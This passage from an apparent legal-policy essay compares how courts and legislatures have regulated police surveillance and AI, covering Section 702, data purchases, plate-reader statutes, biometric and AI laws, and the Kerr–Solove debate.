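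Supporters now want to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before a new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if members wait until next year. Opponents hope for that outcome, and Senator Ron Wyden says in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he has never felt so close to real reform. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) reports that 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. The question was still open in mid-November. On 4 December, Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, expected a vote on the bill the following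 week.

An expiry date prevents the kind of neglect that left the 180-day rule in place for 40 years. It has worked less well as a deadline, because the agencies could keep collecting data for nine months after the law lapsed.

### Data for sale

The bill that would most restrict government purchases of personal data would also renew Section 702. Wyden and three other senators, two of them Republicans, introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 12 March. According to Rep. Lofgren's office (*The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, 2026), federal agencies would need a warrant to buy Americans' data from brokers or to search Section 702 material for it. Federal law enforcement would also need a warrant to obtain location data and web browsing, search and chatbot records.

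The bill would settle several questions that *Chatrie* left open, including whether federal agents need a warrant for the restaurant owner's chats. It would not help the nurse if her local police had bought the weather app's data, because its purchase ban covers only the federal government. Modern Action, a bill tracker, listed the House version as still in committee in August.

Nobody outside federal law enforcement agencies knows how much commercial data they buy. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies published their first statistics on commercial data in September, and argues that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement. Without such a requirement, a ban on purchases would be hard to enforce.

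### What states and cities did

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried about who might acquire their prints. The Act requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless one, without having to prove any further harm.

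This right to sue made the statute effective. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over software that suggested names for people in photographs. In 2022 Clearview AI, whose face matches later appeared in the Cleveland murder case, agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed to stop selling access to Illinois police for five years, even though the Act does not apply to the police.

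In 2023, the state's highest court held that a company broke the law each time it scanned a worker's finger, so damages could add up with every scan. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The judges suggested that legislators look at the problem. In August 2024, the legislature limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same method, a quick change compared with those to the 1986 Act.

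The table compares some early state and city laws with early police use of the techniques they cover.

| Practice | Early use by police or agencies | Early law | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-site simulators | By 1995 | Washington State required a warrant, 2015 | At least 20 |
| Plate readers | 1998 | New Hampshire banned most uses, 2007 | 9 |
| Face recognition | 2001 | San Francisco banned use by city agencies, 2019 | 18 |
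| Geofences | 2016 | Utah set rules for warrants, 2023 | 7 |
| Purchased location data | By 2017 | Montana restricted purchases by its own agencies, 2025 | At least 8 |

The date for plate readers comes from *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026). The face recognition date is that of a Super Bowl in Tampa where police scanned the crowd.

These delays are only a little shorter than the Supreme Court's, and each law covers a single state or city. But legislators have acted on cell-site simulators, which the Supreme Court has never considered, and Utah addressed geofences three years before the Court did. Utah's statute requires officers to warn the magistrate that the data may include people uninvolved in the crime. A printed warning may help if the typical review lasts three minutes. The companies must also withhold users' identities at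 first.

Legislatures can also reverse a policy quickly. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without specific legislative approval, then allowed it under certain conditions a year later.

### Rules for plate readers

At least 28 states had statutes on plate readers by November 2026, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*. Most of the recent legislative activity came long after the cameras were introduced. News From The States reported that lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted any, and California's governor vetoed one. By May 2026, lawmakers in 35 states had proposed nearly 100 bills for that year.

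Immigration enforcement was one reason for Washington's new statute. OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) explains that the statute responded to University of Washington research. The researchers found that some local police had given the US Border Patrol access to their license plate databases, and that in other cases the agency had access without express permission.

Washington now allows police to use the cameras only for certain purposes, such as investigating felonies and gross misdemeanours, recovering stolen vehicles and finding missing people. They must delete the data after 21 days unless it is evidence. A deputy there could not look up a car's past movements because of an ordinary traffic violation, one of the reasons Deputy Alaniz gave in Oklahoma. Legislators did not have to decide whether a lookup is a search to set this limit, a question on which Judge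 Hill and Judge Lewis disagreed.

Other states chose different terms:

- Oregon's statute took effect on 31 March 2026. It lets residents sue companies that sell or misuse the data, according to Nanguneri (2026), in *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*.
- Kentucky's governor signed limits on the use and sale of plate data on 10 April, as the Kentucky Legislature's *House Bill 58* (2026) records.
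- Connecticut's restrictions on police and other public agencies began on 1 October, according to Chen (2026), in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*.
- North Carolina has let police keep most data for up to 90 days since 2015, according to a list of state statutes by the digital rights group EFF.

A driver's protection therefore depends on which state's cameras record the car. It also depends on whether anyone enforces the rules, as the secret use of face recognition in New Orleans showed. Oregon's right to sue may help for the same reason Illinois's did, though someone still has to discover the misuse.

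### Cancelling the contract

A city council can stop using plate readers without a statute or a court ruling. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew their contracts. The reasons vary. Institute for Justice (2026) lists the village of Greenport, New York, which acted in October 2026 after vandalism and a heated public debate, and Custer County, Colorado, whose sheriff's department cited privacy. In Cumberland, Rhode Island, a lawsuit over a false arrest led the council to vote six to one to end its Flock contract before any judge had decided the case.

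Eighty is small compared with the more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies that had contracts with Flock in February, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some cities may also replace one system with another. Stanley (2026) warns in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* that a new supplier will not necessarily solve the privacy problems. Residents of a city without cameras also still drive through places that have them.

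### AI statutes and their deadlines

Colorado passed the first broad American statute on automated decisions in May 2024. It would have required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It would also have entitled people like Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, to notice, an explanation of a bad result and a chance to appeal.

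Colorado's Act never took effect in its original form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 after companies complained about the cost and the governor asked for changes. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower statute, due to take effect in January 2027. Colorado had legislated before most of the harm reached court, but two years later its legislation had not yet protected anyone.

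The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has had a more mixed record. Some of its bans took effect on time in February 2025, including one that forbids companies to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or a suspect in a serious crime, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. Britain has no comparable statute.

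The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include software used in areas such as hiring, welfare and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move that date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready. At the rate METR reported in November, AI time horizons would double more than four times during the 16-month delay.

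Legislators also had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the Act before passing it. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The new chapter's rules began to apply in August 2025.

In the United States, state AI laws may also have to survive federal opposition. The House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them in May 2025, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one. In December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development. The December order had proposed sparing state rules on government use of AI, so a state limit on police use of AI would be safer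 than one on private employers' software.

### Voluntary commitments

Governments can get promises from AI companies much faster than they can pass statutes. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Trump administration. The White House said on 3 December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

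California's SB 53, which the governor signed exactly a year before the accord, legally required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation was small for such companies, but they could not escape the duties by withdrawing from an agreement. The accord by itself gives a person harmed by an AI system no right to sue, though a broken promise may still support a legal claim if the company misled customers or investors about it.

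### An old wiretap law and a new listener

Judges sometimes apply an old statute to AI without waiting for a legislature to act. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 bars outsiders from listening in on a call without the consent of everyone on it, and people can claim $5,000 for each violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google over a product that listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the staff.

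Google argued that it was only supplying the companies with a tool, like a tape recorder. Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley*, let the case proceed in February 2025. She held that Google could count as an outsider because the customers alleged that it could use the calls to train its own AI models. They did not have to show that it had done so.

Judge Lin's reading applies a statute from the age of wiretaps to a business practice that legislators could not have known about when they wrote it. Under her test, a company that wants to use an AI call assistant has good reason to check whether its contract lets the supplier train on the calls, even if the supplier has no plans to do so. Other judges ask whether the supplier actually used the conversations for its own purposes, so whether the same software is lawful may depend on the judge. In October 2025, another federal judge in California,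 Vince Chhabria, called the statute's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it. A bill to exempt ordinary commercial uses had passed the state Senate unanimously that June, then stalled in the Assembly.

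## Should courts or legislatures set the first rule?

Judge Chhabria wanted legislators, not judges, to repair California's wiretap statute. Kerr (2004), in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, made a much broader case for legislatures. He wrote that nearly every scholar in the field thought courts should respond first when technology threatens privacy, with legislatures "a distant second". Kerr instead wanted courts to be cautious while a technology was changing quickly, and to leave the main rules to legislatures. He argued that legislatures write clearer and more flexible rules, and that they understand technology and keep up with change better than courts do.

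Solove (2005), in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, disputed Kerr's argument that courts should defer to legislatures. He doubted that either institution had a strong advantage and concluded that judges had no reason to defer.

Justice Alito took a position close to Kerr's in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision. He wrote that even after *Katz*, the Court had recognised that legislatures "still bore primary responsibility" for regulating new investigation methods. Justice Barrett joined that part of his dissent, but Justice Thomas did not. Alito relied on the cases about housing inspections and DNA samples, and on *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which the Court allowed warrantless inspections under a state scheme against car theft. These precedents support respecting standards that a legislature or agency has written, but Congress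 had written none for geofences, so they don't establish what a court should do until Congress acts.

### Kerr's claims against the record

Kerr argued that Fourth Amendment rules trail statutes by at least a decade. One of his examples was the pen register, a device that records dialled numbers. Police used it widely by the 1960s, but the Supreme Court did not rule on it until 1979. Solove pointed out that Congress did not legislate on pen registers until 1986. He counted only five years in which Congress made major changes to electronic surveillance law, 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001, and it rushed the last changes through in the weeks after the September 11 attacks.

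Later events don't clearly favor either side. Email is Kerr's best example, because Congress protected at least some of it 24 years before *Warshak*. State legislatures also acted before the Supreme Court on geofences and cell-site simulators, while the Court acted before Congress on phone location. Solove expected courts to address more questions because they must rule whenever a case raises one. That was too optimistic, given how many disputes end in guilty pleas, and it became less convincing after *Davis* encouraged judges to rule on good faith without deciding whether the search was constitutional.

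Solove's argument about gaps in what statutes cover was stronger. The Wiretap Act does not apply to silent video, but the foreign intelligence statute does, so a foreign spy had more federal statutory protection from a hidden camera than an American citizen. Federal medical privacy rules covered a diagnosis in a hospital's files but not the same diagnosis on a health website. Court rulings leave gaps too, since they protect phone location but not bank records. Kerr argued in *Technology, privacy, and the courts*, a reply to other critics, that Congress could regulate almost any device the police use because almost every device crosses state lines. He is probably right, but Congress has seldom used that power to regulate local police.

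Kerr also wanted clear rules because unclear ones invite abuse. Solove answered with Kerr's own description of electronic surveillance law as "famously complex, if not entirely impenetrable". Congress had created eight legal thresholds for it that local officers were supposed to understand. Still, a legislature can choose a number, such as Washington State's 21 days for license plate data. When the Supreme Court drew a line at seven days in *Carpenter*, a dissenting justice called it arbitrary. The Court abandoned that line eight years later in *Chatrie*.

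Specific numbers tend to age badly, as the 180-day line for email did. Calo (2014) credits Kerr himself with later diagnosing how changes in technology and constitutional law had left the 1986 Act outdated. The Court's mistakes have lasted as long. *Olmstead* stood for 39 years, and *Miller* is now 50 years old. But judges can narrow an old precedent while deciding an ordinary case, whereas Congress has to pass a bill. The statutes have probably aged worse, although an outdated email statute still gave people more protection than they had without one.

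### Who gets the facts wrong

Kerr's general argument about expertise is more persuasive than his example. In *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*, a passage he posted online in 2010, he noted that judges work from a brief factual record, narrow legal arguments and a short hearing. That is enough for a traffic stop, but with encryption or data mining, judges often rely on "questionable metaphors" and can't tell whether the facts before them are typical. The Supreme Court had just heard argument in *Quon*, where some justices struggled with how pagers work.

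Kerr's example was *United States v. Bach*, in which a federal judge held that an officer must be physically present when an internet provider carries out a search warrant on its own servers. The judge meant to protect privacy, but Kerr thought the rule would either slow investigations for no benefit or require police to station officers permanently at internet companies. An appeals court reversed the decision after Kerr filed a brief explaining the technology. Solove fairly called this a success for the courts, but it depended on an expert volunteering to help.

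Legislators can consult their own experts, but only if they have them. Cato Unbound's *Making Sure Congress Isn’t Outgunned* (2019) describes how a decade of cuts to Congress's running costs drove out experienced staff. It also describes a struggle over $6 million to restart Congress's technology office. The fate of the 1986 Act showed that even good advice has limits.

Legislatures seem better placed to judge what the public thinks. Justice Gorsuch complained in *Chatrie* that the Court is not equipped to find out what privacy most Americans expect, although the *Katz* test may require it to do so.

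In his reply, *Congress, the Courts, and New Technologies* (2005), Kerr made a good objection to Solove's whole method. By Solove's account, Kerr said that Solove was comparing real statutes with an idealised Fourth Amendment. Solove answered that Kerr was recommending what courts should do in future, so it was fair to ask what would have happened if they had acted. That question is fair, but the comparison should include what courts do after they act. In the years after *Carpenter*, courts issued cursory opinions, set conflicting time limits and let convictions stand under the good-faith exception.

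### The case in front of the judge

Schauer thinks a live dispute can mislead a judge who is making a rule, because the rule will also cover many people the judge never sees. Lawyers have traditionally thought that a live dispute helps judges make good rules, because they can see the people and facts a rule will affect.

Search law has its own version of this problem because the people in these disputes have usually committed crimes. In *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book, Tokson observes that nearly every story in the book involves police successfully investigating a criminal. He contrasts these stories with that of Randal Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia over purses stolen in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Face recognition software had misidentified him, and he spent six days in jail.

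Judges can correct for this bias by considering people who are not parties to the case, as Justice Kagan did in *Chatrie* when she wrote about patients, gun owners and people at political rallies. This is harder for a trial judge who insists on ruling only on the facts presented.

Legislatures also sometimes make law in response to a single case. Rachlinski (2006) contrasts courts, which build law from the ground up, with legislatures, which build it from the top down, but he also cites a 2005 federal statute about a single patient, Terri Schiavo, which Congress declared was no precedent for future legislation. One company's bankruptcy prompted the Illinois biometrics statute. But legislators can hear from anyone before they vote, while a judge hears mainly from two parties and whoever files a brief.

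### What it costs to rewrite a rule

A legal rule, such as a 21-day deletion limit, settles the details in advance, while a standard, such as the ban on "unreasonable" searches, leaves them for later. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, compared the costs of each in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Rules are expensive to write because someone has to work out the details first, and standards are expensive to apply because lawyers and judges have to work them out in each dispute.

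Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $10 million to write and $5,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $50,000 per case to apply. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $45,000 per case, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 200 cases.

| Cases | Rule | Standard | Rule that needs one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10.25 million | $3.5 million | $20.25 million |
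| 200 | $11 million | $11 million | $21 million |
| 500 | $12.5 million | $26 million | $22.5 million |
| 1,000 | $15 million | $51 million | $25 million |

If the technology changes and legislators must rewrite the rule at full cost, legislating becomes cheaper than ruling case by case after about 422 cases instead of 200. Each further rewrite adds about 222 cases. At 100 cases a year, each new version would have to last a little over two years to recover its cost, and a rule tied to what AI can do may well not last that long.

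This favours standards in periods of rapid change. Han, writing in the *UC Davis Law Review*, argues that courts should now accept more open-ended constitutional doctrines because old bright-line rules fit new circumstances too poorly. But police work is a reason to prefer clear rules, since officers apply search law far more often than judges do, usually without a lawyer beside them.

The example also assumes that someone will rewrite outdated rules. Legislators spend nothing by leaving one in place, while the people it no longer protects bear the harm. Kaplow recognised that as courts decide cases, their precedents turn a standard into something more like a rule. Later disputes then become cheaper to resolve, but this process was slow after *Carpenter*.

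Kaplow's comparison is more useful for deciding what kind of law to write than for deciding who should write it, because courts and legislatures can both write either strict or open-ended law. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court set a fairly strict rule about phone location, while California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute, leaves judges to decide what is unfair.

### Who lobbies, and who is missing

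Police chiefs, prosecutors and equipment suppliers can tell legislators about crimes that a new tool solved. The people whom a limit on the tool would protect often don't know they will need it. A nurse is unlikely to write to her representative about software that might one day infer from her movements that she attends Alcoholics Anonymous. Criminal suspects do know they need protection, but few politicians want to campaign for them.

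Technology companies sometimes argue for privacy because their customers want it, and they supported the email warrant bill that stalled in the Senate. They are less helpful when a rule would restrict their own business, as Colorado found with its AI statute. Established firms may welcome complicated rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Legislators respond better when many voters can see the surveillance. License plate readers stand beside the road and record everyone who drives past, which helps explain why dozens of cities have dropped them. Disabled people whose care hours depend on a formula have much less political influence. In Idaho and Arkansas they went to court, where a valid claim can succeed without majority support. That is a good reason to keep judges involved even where a legislature has more expertise.

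Both institutions also depend on the agencies they are trying to restrain. After Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, the Justice Department decided that the statute banned only the disclosure of intercepted calls at trial. The FBI kept tapping phones, and Solove says its director, J. Edgar Hoover, used the results to blackmail people. Courts kept the recordings out of federal trials, but that could not prevent their use for blackmail.

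### A constitutional floor with statutory detail

Most participants in this debate would accept some division of labour. Swire, in *Katz is dead. Long live Katz*, proposed that the Supreme Court at least announce basic principles and let Congress supply the details. Solove favoured the same arrangement and took *Berger* and the Wiretap Act as the model.

Under Solove's version, a court would ask whether a statute limits the scope of searches, directs them at particular suspects and provides real oversight of the police. The statute would not have to copy the usual warrant rules. Congress could, for example, let officers use thermal imagers with a court order short of a warrant if other safeguards made up the difference.

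This design addresses the weak protection that Congress gave bank records and dialled numbers after the Court had required none. It also spares judges from inventing deletion periods. But everyone still has to wait for the first ruling, and Congress may not legislate afterwards. Eight years after *Carpenter*, it has not written rules for phone location data.

Judges also have to decide how much a statute should affect their reading of the Constitution. Kerr found in *The Effect of Legislation on Fourth Amendment Protection* (2017) that some courts borrow the legislature's judgment, some leave the matter to a statute where one exists, and some interpret the Constitution independently of the statute. He now favours independence. This is slightly at odds with his 2004 article, since leaving the matter to a statute resembles the caution he recommended then.

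Kerr's reasons are good, though. Congress gave dialled numbers only weak protection. A judge who cited that statute as proof that people expect privacy, and then required a warrant, would be relying on Congress's decision to protect the numbers while ignoring its decision to protect them only weakly. A lack of legislation can mislead too. No American statute seems to require police to get a warrant before entering a home, because the Fourth Amendment already does. Kerr also fears that if statutes affected constitutional rights, every privacy bill would become a fight over the Constitution.

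The Norfolk plate reader case shows how that might happen. Judge Davis treated Virginia's 21-day storage limit as some indication of what the public accepts, and this helped the city. Privacy campaigners who win a modest statute could therefore weaken their own constitutional claim. (Even a judge who followed Kerr could consider the 21 days as a fact about how much the system reveals.)

Kahn-Fogel, in *The Benefits of Using Investigative Legislation to Interpret the Fourth Amendment*, thinks Kerr goes too far in keeping statutes out of Fourth Amendment interpretation. Kahn-Fogel would let courts consult statutes only to decide whether a search took place, and only when the statutes show a broad national consensus. License plate readers would be a hard case for this approach, because state rules range from a near-ban in New Hampshire to 90 days of storage in North Carolina. Keeping statutes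 and constitutional interpretation separate gives people two independent chances of protection, but it ignores what legislators have learned and makes police follow two sets of rules.

### Other ways to combine them

An expiry date keeps legislators from neglecting a law but does not make them agree, as Section 702 showed. It is also hard to choose how long the law should last, because AI is changing quickly. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, would double six or seven times in two years.

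Congress could instead pass a broad statute and let an agency update the details. This makes the rules easier to revise and lets experts do the revising. Safety rules for AI developers probably need such an agency most because, as Shavell's model predicts, damages do little to deter a company from causing a harm too large for it to pay for. But a new administration can reverse an agency's policy, as happened with employment discrimination, and federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. The details can also arrive late, as the European Union's technical standards did.

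Canada's federal government can get an early ruling by putting a legal question to the country's Supreme Court without waiting for a lawsuit. This avoids the problems of standing, guilty pleas and good faith, but the judges may have to rule without a real example of how the technology has been used. American federal courts cannot give such advisory opinions.

Mandatory disclosure would bring American courts more ordinary cases. In his 2025 book, Kerr argues against applying the Fourth Amendment to government purchases of private data, partly because few court cases involve such purchases. Tokson replies that agencies work hard to keep the purchases out of court documents, and that some sellers' contracts forbid any mention of them in legal proceedings. If he is right, the lack of cases doesn't show that the practice is rare, and it is a reason to require disclosure.

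Magistrates need the same information. The detective who sought the warrant for Reid attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention face recognition. A disclosure rule would have given the magistrate a reason to ask what else connected Reid to the theft. The rule would not stop defendants from pleading guilty or judges from admitting evidence on good-faith grounds. People the police watch but never charge would need separate notice and, as in Illinois, a right to sue.
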